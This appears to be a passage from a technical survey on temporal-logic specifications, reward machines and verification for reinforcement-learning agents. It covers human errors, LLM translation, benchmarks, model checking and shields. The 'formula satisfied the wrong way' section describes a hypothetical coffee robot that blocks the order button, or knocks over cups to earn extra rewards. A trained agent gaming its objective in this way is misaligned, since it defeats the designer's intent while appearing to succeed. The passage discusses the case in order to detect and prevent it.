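A perfect detector doesn't help if the machine describes the wrong task. So far, we have assumed that the designer has the right formula or machine. In practice, designers misuse operators, rely on a language model to translate the task description, or have no specification, only recordings of the task and its rewards.

### Reading and writing temporal logic

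In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misunderstand LTL. They trace the study to a research talk on robot planning, where the speaker made a mistake while explaining LTL and an audience with some knowledge of the logic did not notice. They first tested 90 students to find questions that people get wrong. They then gave the best of these questions to 57 students in an applied logic course, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether given sequences satisfied a formula.

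| Group | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Mistakes in writing the specification matter more here because the agent trains on whatever the designer wrote. The most common mistake was leaving out "always" (G). A designer who wants every request to lead to a delivery, but writes request → F delivery instead of G(request → F delivery), constrains only requests made at the first step. If nobody requests coffee at that step, the formula is true whatever the robot does afterwards.

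"Until" also caused trouble. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 read x U y as if y never had to happen. Such a reader would think that (¬delivery) U request allows a day without any orders, when in fact it requires somebody to order. Others wrote (G red) U ¬red for a light that stays red until it goes off. That formula is true only if the light is off at the start, because "always red" rules out its ever going off later. (The paper calls the formula unsatisfiable, which overlooks this case.)

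Finite sequences create additional ways to get a formula wrong. In LTLf, G X red is false of every sequence, because the last step has no next step. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed 24 people through a symposium on these logics, and 34 per cent of the formulas the respondents wrote were wrong. Two classes of students who had just studied LTLf got 21 and 25 per cent wrong. The students' lower error rates don't show that they knew more, because the groups answered different selections of questions and many of the symposium's attendees had only 15 minutes.

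### Judging whether a specification is safe

A designer who has a formula still has to decide whether it rules out everything it should. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this skill with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, with a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how the blue team could move. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

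When participants in the study by Siu and colleagues judged whether specifications were valid, their average accuracy was 45 per cent. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to give that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which a check is supposed to catch. Replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people.

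In a follow-up, also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to judge ten specifications each, this time only as "valid" or "invalid". Two groups had to produce examples before answering, either three winning routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". Software told one of these groups whether its routes met the specification. That group scored 67 per cent, the group without feedback 66 per cent and a control group 62 per cent, but the differences were not statistically significant. Producing examples roughly doubled the time people spent.

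The rule about examples may explain the disappointing result. A flawed specification usually allows many winning routes, so finding three of them is weak evidence that the specification is correct. On the flawed specifications, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to include routes that met the specification. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

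Both studies used small games and mostly lay participants, so a professional with good tools would probably do better. The tendency to approve is still a concern, because several of the remedies below end with a person confirming that a specification looks right.

### A formula that the agent satisfies in the wrong way

A designer can also avoid every mistake in logic and still get the wrong behaviour. Take the coffee formula again:

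G (request → F delivery)

Suppose people order by pressing a button in the corridor, and the robot can park in front of it. Each delivery trip carries a 2 per cent risk that the robot breaks down permanently. On a day with ten orders, a robot that tries to serve them all satisfies the formula with probability 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. A robot that blocks the button satisfies it with probability 1, because there are no requests to answer. An agent that maximises the satisfaction probability will therefore learn to block the button.

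A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for each order served gives nothing to a robot that stays parked. However, it can give the robot an incentive to cause extra orders. If the robot knocks over a cup after delivering it, the same person may order again, and serving that order earns a second reward.

Verification engineers call a formula vacuously satisfied when part of it plays no role in making it true. A vacuity check replaces that part with something stronger and tests whether the formula still holds. Replacing "F delivery" with "false" in G(request → F delivery) gives G ¬request. If the policy satisfies this stronger formula about as often as the original, its success has nothing to do with deliveries. For a trained network, one can estimate this in a simulator by measuring the share of successful runs that contain no request.

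A positive result calls for a closer look but does not prove a fault, because the office may have had a quiet day. Similarly, nobody would object if "every fire triggers the alarm" held because there were no fires. Comparing the number of requests with and without the robot shows whether the day was quiet or the robot prevented requests. Adding F request to the formula is a poor fix because the robot would then fail on days when nobody wants coffee, and on other days it could serve one order and then block the button. A clause against parking at the button is better, although it does not close loopholes that nobody has thought of.

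Example sequences can help a designer think of such loopholes. The simplest sequence that satisfies the coffee formula is one in which nothing ever happens, and seeing it at the top of a list gives a designer reason to ask how the robot might bring it about. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool called STL Debugger that generates examples for signal temporal logic. The user writes a formula, uses the examples to see what it means, often finds that it differs from what they intended, and revises it. The researchers used the tool to formalise dangerous traffic situations and found it useful even though they have a background in logic. Their experience is encouraging, but it is not a controlled test. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people the sequences that only just satisfy a formula, since these are the most likely to violate the intention,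 but they have not tried it.

None of these studies had a comparison group that wrote numerical rewards for the same tasks, so the error rates do not show that logic is the worse choice. Specialists get numerical rewards wrong too. Knox and colleagues' review of driving rewards found some that tolerated crashes because the numbers had the right signs but the wrong proportions, an error that no single drive exposes. A wrong formula always departs from the designer's intention on some specific sequence, which makes it easier to correct, provided someone looks at that sequence.

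### Translation by language models

People read formulas better than they write them, so one option is to have a language model write them. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for controller design. The user states a requirement in English, and a language model translates it into LTL. A program with fixed grammar rules then translates the formula back into English, so that G p becomes "always p holds", and the user confirms or rejects this sentence. The software builds the Büchi automaton and the controller only after this check.

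The accuracy test used 897 different randomly generated formulas and 578 rewritten versions. Each had four English descriptions, one in the fixed grammar and three paraphrased by language models. The table gives the share of correct translations when the prompt included a few examples. The last column covers an older benchmark with only about 40 distinct formulas.

| Model | Random formulas | Older benchmark |
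|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 74% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47% | 69% |

Accuracy fell as formulas became longer or more deeply nested, or needed larger automata. Random formulas are a severe test, since few designers would write one with nine nested time operators. The figures date from June 2026, so they may understate what newer models can do. The original paper on the older benchmark reported accuracies of 95 to 100 per cent, which suggests that figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

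Some of the errors were in the English. Reviewers checked every paraphrase that all the models had mistranslated and corrected the faulty ones. They rewrote 29 per cent of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

The score also depends on what counts as correct. Comparing strings is too strict, because two different strings, such as ¬F ¬p and G p, can mean the same thing. Bayat and colleagues accept any formula that is true of exactly the same sequences as the reference, which software can check with automata. Even this can be stricter than the application needs. For example, G (request → X F delivery) is not equivalent to the coffee formula, because it requires a delivery at a later step than the request. This difference has no effect in an office where a request and a delivery never happen on the same step.

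An automatic equivalence check also needs both formulas to use the same propositions. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which uses a logic for describing what agents have a strategy to achieve, lets the translator choose its own proposition names. It therefore counts exact matches first, then uses a second language model to judge whether the remaining formulas mean the same as the reference formulas. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), reviewers compared the meaning of each formula with the requirement and used a handwritten formula only as a guide.

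Well-formed output is a poor sign of a correct translation. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced grammatical output 94 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of its output was equivalent to the intended formula. The system also checks that a formula can be satisfied and is not trivially true, and 86 per cent of its output passed all three checks. About two-thirds of the formulas that passed were still wrong. General-purpose models from 2024 got at most 15 per cent right on the same test.

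Small models benefit most from extra help. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricts a model's output to valid LTL syntax and adds relevant examples to the prompt, which raised Mistral-7B's share of correct formulas from 7 to about 40 per cent. Mistral-7B is small enough to run locally, so this improvement matters to organisations that can't send their requirements to an outside company.

User confirmation is the main safeguard against a grammatical but wrong formula, but the experiments with people suggest that it is weak. English text did not help the participants in the capture-the-flag study, and people tended to approve what they saw. Back-translation also can't reveal the parked robot, because "Always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a delivery" is exactly what the user asked for.

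### From a task description to a reward machine

A language model can also write the reward machine directly. *RM-VLM* uses Gemma-4-31B, the vision-language model described earlier as a detector, to write the machines too. The model first reads the descriptions of all the tasks in an environment and proposes a shared set of propositions. For each task, it then writes a separate small machine for every part that the agent can complete independently, and software combines these into one machine.

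This division into parts was essential for some tasks that can be done in more than one order. For "Open both the drawer and the window", the model only has to write two trivial machines, and the software works out that either may be opened first. When the model had to write the whole machine at once, it failed all ten attempts at this task and at each of two other robot-arm tasks of this kind. Over 12 tasks with ten attempts each, it produced a correct machine 87 times when writing it whole and 120 times when writing it in parts. An expert supplied the propositions for those attempts. When the model used its own propositions, it succeeded 114 times.

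A generated machine counts as correct if it and an expert's machine accept the same shortest sequences of labels, up to a length of 15. The model's propositions can differ from the expert's, such as one for each of six objects instead of three for colours and two for shapes. The same model then translated between the two sets, so the test was not fully independent of the system being tested.

All six failures were malformed machines, such as ones with two transitions for the same label. Software can detect such errors before training starts, which makes them much less dangerous than a well-formed machine for the wrong task. The success rate was probably high largely because the task descriptions were short, precise sentences such as "Pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball, in that order."

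Parac and Ardon trained every policy with the experts' machines, so their results are evidence for using a machine, but not for using a generated one. They compared these policies with two methods that query the vision-language model about the whole task, and with plain imitation of the recordings. On a grid where the agent must visit three triangles in a given order, the policy trained with the machine succeeded in every test episode, while the best alternative succeeded in 31 per cent. When the agent had to visit six objects in an order that depended on their colours, the policy trained with the machine succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes and the alternatives in almost none.

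The alternatives lacked memory, and a picture of the grid does not show which objects the agent has already visited. For "reach a triangle, then a circle", the model's estimates of progress correlated at only 0.54 with the true order of the frames. When its labels split the recording into two stages and it estimated progress in each stage separately, the correlation rose to 0.99.

Success also depended heavily on the learning algorithm. With the same rewards, a second algorithm raised success from 53 to 92 per cent on the task of closing and locking the drawer and window, but it did worse than the first on the two tasks with a cube, at 61 and 47 per cent.

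Other systems require more from the programmer. According to Parac and Ardon, *ARM-FM*, the 2025 method that solved difficult exploration tasks, needs access to the environment's source code because a foundation model writes its labelling function as code. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, also from 2025, learns its labelling function from recordings that people have labelled. In online training on the grid, agents that used the vision-language model's labels did as well as agents trained with *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*.

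### Inferring a machine from rewards

Sometimes a designer can recognise success but cannot describe the rule behind it. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019), the agent infers the machine from the labels and rewards it receives. It starts with a guess and trains with QRM, which updates the Q-function for every machine state after each step. If the rewards in an episode differ from those the machine predicted, the algorithm stores the episode as a counterexample and looks for the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples so far. Training then resumes with that machine.

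In the coffee task, for example, r is a request, d a delivery and n a step with neither, as before. Suppose the first guess has a single state and always predicts 0.

| Episode | Predicted rewards | Actual rewards | A smallest machine that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, n, d | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | one state: every delivery earns 1 |
| d | 1 | 0 | two states: a delivery earns 1 once a step n has occurred |
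| n, d | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | two states: a delivery earns 1 once somebody has made a request |
| r, d, d | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | two states: each request allows one rewarded delivery |

The second machine in the table has the wrong event as its trigger, though it is consistent with the data available at that point. Correcting the error takes another episode.

The machine has to be as small as possible because a large one could memorise the stored episodes, with a new state for every step, and would then predict nothing about new ones. To find the smallest, software checks whether any machine with one state fits the episodes, then two, then three. It writes each check as a formula in ordinary propositional logic and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. The problem is NP-complete, so the search can take very long for large machines. Xu and colleagues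 therefore also use a faster, polynomial-time method.

The agent provably converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if the software always finds a smallest reward machine and the episodes are long enough. In one test, a car had to cross a residential area, stopping for exactly one time unit at junctions on ordinary roads and not at all on priority roads. It received a reward only if it arrived without breaking a rule. The method found optimal policies within 100,000 training steps, while Q-learning with extra memory and a hierarchical deep learner still received almost no reward after as many as two million.

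The agent discovers some wrong guesses faster than others. If the machine predicts a reward where there is none, the agent goes to collect it and finds the counterexample. If the machine predicts no reward where there is one, the agent has no reason to look there and can find it only through random exploration. The method can only recover the rule that the rewards already follow, whether or not that rule is the right one.

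### Inferring a machine from behaviour alone

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer a reward machine without observing rewards or labels. They use only the states an expert passes through and the probability that the expert takes each action after each history. If these probabilities differ between two histories that end in the same environment state, the histories must lead to different reward machine states. Each such pair of histories gives a constraint, and a SAT solver searches for a labelling function and a set of transitions that satisfy all these constraints.

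Histories of |S| · u² steps are provably always enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For a patrol of four rooms on a grid of 16 squares, with u = 4, this is 256 steps. In practice, nine steps were enough to recover the right machine and the right grouping of squares, but even these produced 414 million constraints.

The active version queries only informative histories. It samples the machines that still fit and looks for a pair of histories that lead to the same state in about half of them and to different states in the rest. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, that eliminates about half of the candidates. In the patrol task, 1,152 solutions remained after six steps. Of these, 36 were the correct machine with its states and labels renamed in different ways. With the larger of two sample sizes,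 only those 36 remained by a history length of 13 in about 97 per cent of trials. Random queries still left 378 on average. The active version also took half the time and needed 0.3 million constraints.

Shehab and colleagues call their method a foundational step. The method assumes a small, discrete environment and exact knowledge of the expert's action probabilities. If those probabilities are estimated from recordings, two histories that belong to the same machine state can appear by chance to lead to different behaviour, and the solver would then assign them to different states.

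### Machines that the data cannot tell apart

The four coffee episodes do not show what happens if a second request arrives while an order is outstanding. In one two-state machine that fits the episodes, the order stays outstanding, while in another the second request cancels the first. Both machines are as small as possible, so preferring small machines does not decide between them.

Xu and colleagues note that several reward machines can encode the same reward function, agreeing on every label sequence that the environment permits and differing on others. Suppose a robot works in an office with one customer, who never orders coffee twice before being served. Training there cannot rule out a machine in which two requests in a row mean no coffee, and using that machine makes no difference in that office. If the robot moves to an office with two customers, two requests can come in a row, and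 the machine will then give the wrong result. The proof of convergence covers only the environment in which the agent trained.

A reward machine inferred from rewards can only contain rules that made a difference in the data, so prohibitions are especially easy to miss. If the training office had no decorations, or the agent never stepped on one, no episode will show that breaking a decoration matters, and the smallest machine that fits the data will omit the rule. A person who writes the specification can forbid something that has never happened.

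Behaviour alone is even more ambiguous. A robot that always walks round a rug may do so because the rug is forbidden or because the way round is shorter. An expert reveals more if it sometimes takes worse actions, and takes them less often the worse they are. Shehab and colleagues assume such an expert, but many reward functions still fit the same action probabilities. For instance, adding shaping terms to the rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged.

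Before moving an inferred machine to a new environment, a designer can have software compute the shortest label sequence on which two candidate machines disagree. For the coffee robot, that sequence is r, r, d. The designer can then ask a person whether the delivery at the end deserves a reward, which is much easier to answer than whether an entire specification is valid.

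## How reliably trained policies satisfy their specifications

A network can fail a specification even when the formula is correct and the detector makes no mistakes. The convergence theorems do not cover neural networks, so evidence that a policy satisfies its specification has to come from measuring the trained agent's behavior or checking the finished policy.

Many recent measurements concern agents that must follow many different formulas. A robot that gets a new errand every hour cannot train for hours on each one, so researchers look for policies that also work on formulas the agent has not seen.

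### Planning over separate policies

In SPECTRL, a specification language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced in 2019, a task can be to achieve a goal, keep a condition true in the meantime, do one task after another, or do either of two tasks. DiRL, which they developed with Bansal in 2021, turns such a task into a graph. Each vertex is a set of states, such as being at a coffee station, and each edge is a short task, such as walking from there to the office without stepping on a decoration. DiRL trains one policy per edge, estimates its success rate p by simulation, and gives the edge a weight of −log p. The path with the lowest total weight is then the one most likely to succeed.

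Suppose the robot reaches the nearer of two coffee stations 99 per cent of the time and gets from there to the office 80 per cent of the time. For the other station, the rates are 90 and 95 per cent. The negative log probability of completing the route is 0.233 through the nearer station and 0.157 through the other. DiRL minimizes this quantity, so it chooses the other station even though it is harder to reach. The robot then delivers the coffee about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent through the nearer station.

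The success rate of the second edge depends on where the first policy leaves the robot. DiRL therefore works outwards from the start and trains each edge from the states where the best path so far ends. Like the options described earlier, each policy is still optimized only for its own edge. A new task can also contain edges that DiRL has not trained.

### One network for many formulas

LTL2Action (Vaezipoor et al., 2021) gives the formula itself to the network. After every step, software updates the formula using the progression described earlier. A second network reads the remaining formula as a tree, with each operator above its operands. Information moves up one level per round of computation, so with eight rounds, parts of the formula more than eight levels below the top cannot affect the agent's behaviour. Training uses random formulas of increasing depth.

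Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, use sequences from the automaton instead, and training involves no formulas. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a random sequence such as "reach a while avoiding b, then reach c". It earns 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid, which also ends the episode. The sequences get longer as the agent improves.

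At test time, software compiles the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and searches for every path to an accepting loop. Each path becomes a sequence of things to reach and avoid. The agent follows the sequence with the highest value under its value network, and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state. For (F green or F yellow) ∧ G ¬blue, there are two sequences, one for reaching green and one for reaching yellow, both while avoiding blue. If a blue zone lies in front of the green zone, the agent should head for yellow.

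The agent discounts every step, so it may give up some reliability for speed, as the robot did when it jumped instead of waiting at the door. Jackermeier and Abate acknowledge that their objective does not guarantee the highest satisfaction probability, but they accept this because they consider efficiency important in practice.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which shows the network only the current step of the sequence. It treats avoidance as a hard constraint and uses a separate network to estimate the worst future violation. It also simplifies the agent's observations. If a robot has one distance sensor per colour, for example, software merges the readings for all forbidden colours into one and passes on only that and the reading for the target colour. "Reach red, avoid blue" and "reach green, avoid yellow" then become the same task for the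 network, so it has much less to learn.

### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) compared six such methods in four simulated environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each on two squares. In ZoneEnv, a point robot steers between coloured circles. In the arm environment, a seven-jointed robot arm must touch coloured spheres, and in Warehouse, a robot carries vases and crates between regions. For each method and environment, the study trained ten networks and tested each on ten formulas, with 512 episodes per formula. The table gives average success rates on formulas that an agent can satisfy in finite time.

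| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 42% | 43% | 4% | 34% |
| GCRL-LTL | 94% | 93% | 55% | not applicable |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 92% | 51% | 80% |
| SemLTL | 79% | 83% | 51% | 83% |
| StructLTL | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| GenZ-LTL, full view | 93% | 96% | 45% | 84% |
| GenZ-LTL, simplified view | 99% | 100% | 100% | not applicable |

GCRL-LTL trains one network to reach any single proposition and plans over the automaton with costs like DiRL's. SemLTL gives the network a description of what each automaton state means. StructLTL, from *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), extends DeepLTL to steps that combine propositions, such as being in region A while carrying a vase and a crate.

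GenZ-LTL's near-perfect scores depend on a simplified view of the observations, which someone must design for each environment. Without it, the success rate on the robot arm falls from 100 to 45 per cent. In Warehouse, the simplified view cannot be used because the observations do not separate cleanly by proposition.

### Where success falls

Trained policies have more trouble with prohibitions that apply throughout a task than with long sequences. In LetterWorld, the four methods below had little difficulty with a sequence of eight letters and no prohibition, but most did worse on shorter sequences that included a prohibition.

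| Task | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL, simplified view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight letters in order | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Six letters in order, one letter banned throughout | 1% | 97% | 79% | 100% |
| Four letters in order, two letters banned throughout | 2% | 92% | 73% | 100% |
| Four letters banned, with a conditional rule and three letters to visit | 0% | 72% | 53% | 97% |

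LTL2Action probably collapsed because its training formulas contained no permanent bans. An "always" clause also stays in the formula whenever software rewrites it, so the network keeps receiving unfamiliar input until the episode ends. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) reports a similar problem in another benchmark, FlatWorld, a plane with coloured zones, where no agent learned tasks with a global prohibition, even with correct labels.

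Success rates also fall when formulas are longer and more restrictive. Guo and colleagues tested five methods in ZoneEnv on four formulas from earlier work and four harder ones of their own. On the harder formulas, success fell from 57 to 12 per cent for LTL2Action, 88 to 70 for GCRL-LTL, 94 to 70 for RAD-embeddings (which encodes finite automata), 91 to 87 for DeepLTL and 99 to 98 for GenZ-LTL.

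Methods that look only one step ahead can fail when an early choice rules out a later goal. Jackermeier and colleagues built a small test in which the agent first enters one of two conveyor belts and cannot leave it. Both belts pass the early goals, but only one leads to the last goal. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded half the time, no better than always taking the same belt. Methods that use the whole task specification mostly kept high success rates with up to 32 goals.

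In a harder version of ZoneEnv, entering a purple zone makes every green zone disappear. StructLTL succeeded 93 per cent of the time, DeepLTL 84 and GenZ-LTL 70. SemLTL succeeded only 68 per cent of the time although it receives the whole task as input, so a network given this information does not necessarily learn to use it.

More propositions also make training harder, even if the test formulas stay the same. On the robot arm, GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL with the full view had lost most of their success at 11 colours. StructLTL did well with up to nine colours, but its performance then dropped sharply. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of colours, and the network has to learn which part of its input belongs to which colour.

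### What the published numbers measure

An episode can fail because the agent broke a rule or because it ran out of time. On one of the harder ZoneEnv formulas, LTL2Action succeeded in 3 per cent of episodes and broke a rule in 2 per cent, so most episodes ran out of time. On another, it succeeded in 8 per cent and broke a rule in 49 per cent. The success rates are similar, but a designer would regard the failures as very different.

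Average return can hide whether an agent fails by breaking rules or by running out of time. Suppose an agent earns 1 for success, −1 for a violation and 0 for running out of time, without discounting. A return of 0.5 could come from an agent that succeeds in half its episodes and never breaks a rule, or from one that succeeds in three quarters and breaks a rule in the rest. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average returns, which are hard to compare with satisfaction rates.

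Every test ends, so formulas that describe infinite behaviour need a substitute measure. For G F red ∧ G F green, researchers count how many rounds the agent completes. On such tasks in ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL with the simplified view averaged 6.5 rounds per episode, while DeepLTL averaged 3.0. Like the plain reward for Büchi automata, this count measures how often the agent completes a round, not whether it would continue forever. Very low counts are more informative, since SemLTL's average of 0.2 rounds in Warehouse means that it completed none in at least 80 per cent of the episodes.

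For F G yellow, Guo and colleagues count the consecutive steps the agent has spent in a yellow zone up to the end of the episode. They ran infinite tasks for ten times the length of training episodes, or 10,000 steps in ZoneEnv. On two formulas that include a permanent ban, DeepLTL broke the ban in 39 and 38 per cent of runs, and GenZ-LTL in 7 and 3 per cent.

These rates depend on the length of the run. If the risk per step stays constant, a violation rate of 39 per cent over 10,000 steps rises to 99 per cent over 100,000, and a rate of 7 per cent rises to 52 per cent. Over an infinite run, both agents would have a satisfaction probability of 0, because each would eventually violate its specification.

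Success rates from different papers are not directly comparable. For F(a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d in LetterWorld, Guo and colleagues report 87 per cent success for DeepLTL, and Jackermeier and colleagues report 100 per cent. Jackermeier and colleagues' newer benchmark discards random layouts in which the agent cannot reach some square without crossing a letter, which may explain part of the gap.

### How much testing can establish

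If a policy completes 300 test episodes without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 1 per cent, because a policy with a 1 per cent failure rate would have a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05 chance of completing them all. In general, n episodes without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 episodes. A single failure in 300 episodes raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

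Small risks at each step compound over long episodes. A policy that is safe on 99.9 per cent of steps has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps safely, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To have a 95 per cent chance, it must be safe on about 99.995 per cent of steps.

Testing one network for longer does not show how another training run would turn out. On the robot arm, GCRL-LTL's average success rate of 55 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 27 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 38 points across the ten networks. Some must succeed nearly always and others rarely, so the average describes few of them. Jackermeier and colleagues observed this variation directly in a larger version of the conveyor task. Some networks reached 100 per cent, others always entered the same room, and the rest never learned to earn any reward.

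An engineer can train several networks and keep the best, but then has to test it on new episodes. Suppose ten networks each succeed 90 per cent of the time, and the engineer tests each on 20 episodes. There is a 73 per cent chance that at least one network will succeed on all 20, even though it is no better than the others.

The limit of 3/n also applies only to episodes like those in the test. If a person steps in front of the robot in one episode out of a thousand, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 test episodes include no such event. Testers can create the rare event on purpose and measure how the policy responds. To turn that result into an overall failure rate, they need to know how often the event occurs in real use.

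### Checking the policy against a model

In a small environment with known transition probabilities, software can calculate the satisfaction probability instead of estimating it. Take a network trained on the coffee task in the office with 165 squares. The product has 330 states in which the agent makes a decision. An engineer runs the network once for each of them and records its action π(s, u), which turns the product into a Markov chain. The probability x of success from each state then satisfies:

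x(s, u) = Σ p(s′ | s, π(s, u)) · x(s′, u′)

Here x is 1 once the robot has delivered the coffee, and 0 once it has broken a decoration or can no longer reach the office with coffee. These are 330 linear equations, which a computer solves at once. The solution covers every starting square, including those random tests would seldom visit. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm do this for LTL formulas and can handle models with millions of states.

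A continuous environment has infinitely many states, so the engineer divides it into cells. If the network turns left in one part of a cell and right in another, the model has to include both actions. Software then computes the lowest probability of satisfying the specification, given everything that might happen in each cell. This lower bound is valid but can be far below the true probability, and tightening it requires smaller cells.

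The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten intervals per variable, four variables give 10,000 cells. The robot in ZoneEnv observes 69 numbers, which would give 10⁶⁹ cells. Engineers therefore have to check a simplified model with only a few variables, and the proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model matches it. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct.

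### Certificates

A certificate avoids listing the states. It is a function V that gives every state a non-negative number and satisfies conditions that concern only one step at a time. To prove safety, V must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value after the next step must never exceed its current value, which makes it a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start.

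Suppose a robot walks away from a ledge. On each step it gets one pace further away with probability 0.8 and slips one pace back with probability 0.2. With x for the distance in paces, V(x) = 0.25ˣ is a certificate:

0.8 · 0.25ˣ⁺¹ + 0.2 · 0.25ˣ⁻¹ = 0.25ˣ · (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.25ˣ

V is 1 at the ledge and about 0.001 five paces away. A robot that starts five paces away therefore has at most about a 0.1 per cent chance of going over the ledge, however long it walks. Testing could not support that claim, because every test covers only a limited time.

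Other conditions on V prove that something will happen. If V falls by at least 1 on average at every step until the robot reaches its goal, the robot arrives with probability 1, and the average number of steps is at most the starting value of V. For the door that opens with probability 0.05 per step, V can be 20 in front of the door and 0 beyond it, because its average after one step in front of the door is 0.95 · 20 = 19. For "infinitely often", V must fall on average outside the accepting states of the product and may rise by a limited amount inside them. In 2024 Abate, Giacobbe and Roy gave certificates for proving that a system satisfies any given omega-regular objective with probability 1.

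Nobody can guess the certificate V for a neural policy by hand, so researchers train a second network to represent it. Training continues until the conditions hold at a set of sampled states. A checker then looks for violations at other states and adds any it finds to the training data. If it finds none, the certificate is a proof, however it was produced.

The checker has to cover every state, including those between the samples. It can test a fine grid of points and require a margin large enough to cover the most the function can change between neighbouring points. With 1,000 points per variable, a grid over two variables has a million points, and a grid over four has a trillion. Most published examples from 2022 to 2024 had only two or three state variables. The method also requires the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise, because the conditions concern expected values.

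### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks actions that could lead to a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, generating them automatically from a safety formula and a rough model of the environment. The policy can be a network of any size because the shield checks only its actions.

A program that looked only one step ahead, blocking moves that lead to an immediate crash, would step in too late to prevent the crash. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can slow down by 6 metres per second every second needs 8.3 metres to stop, but it moves only 1.25 metres between decisions if it makes one every 0.125 seconds.

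The software therefore calculates the states from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. It starts with all product states in which the formula has not been violated, then repeatedly removes any state where every action might lead outside the set, until there are none left to remove. Each remaining state has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent within the set, and the shield allows only such actions.

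An absolute shield requires a list of the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. If the list includes every transition that occurs and the labels are correct, the agent never violates the formula, even during training. The model needs to include only what matters for safety, so it can be much smaller than the agent's own input. Sometimes, though, no state is safe enough for an absolute shield. If a robot can slip in any direction wherever it stands, for example, the shield can't allow any action. The designer then has to accept some risk and specify how much, which requires a model with transition probabilities.

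A shield also cannot ensure that the agent completes its task. It can enforce "never step on a decoration", but a robot can satisfy that rule by standing still forever, without delivering the coffee.

### A simulated highway

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward machine with a check of this kind. The machine has four states, for keeping or changing lane at a safe or an unsafe distance from other cars. In the safe states, the reward is the car's speed as a fraction of the desired speed, and in the unsafe states it is 0. The current traffic and the car's target lane determine the machine's state, so the machine stores no history and an ordinary Markov reward could replace it.

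The safety check looks up the allowed actions in a table with 16 rows, one for each combination of safe and unsafe distances to four neighbouring cars. If the main network chooses a forbidden action, a second network chooses among the other actions, and then a third if necessary. The system has 11 networks for different sets of available actions. The table below compares the share of test episodes without a collision for this system, a plain DQN, and a simpler method that takes the action with the highest Q-value among those that pass a safety check. In the adversarial versions, nearby cars sometimes swerve into the agent's lane.

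| Scenario | Plain DQN | Best action that passes a check | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 5.0% | 38.0% | 92.9% |
| Merging, adversarial | 62.0% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Exiting, adversarial | 27.5% | 66.6% | 92.7% |

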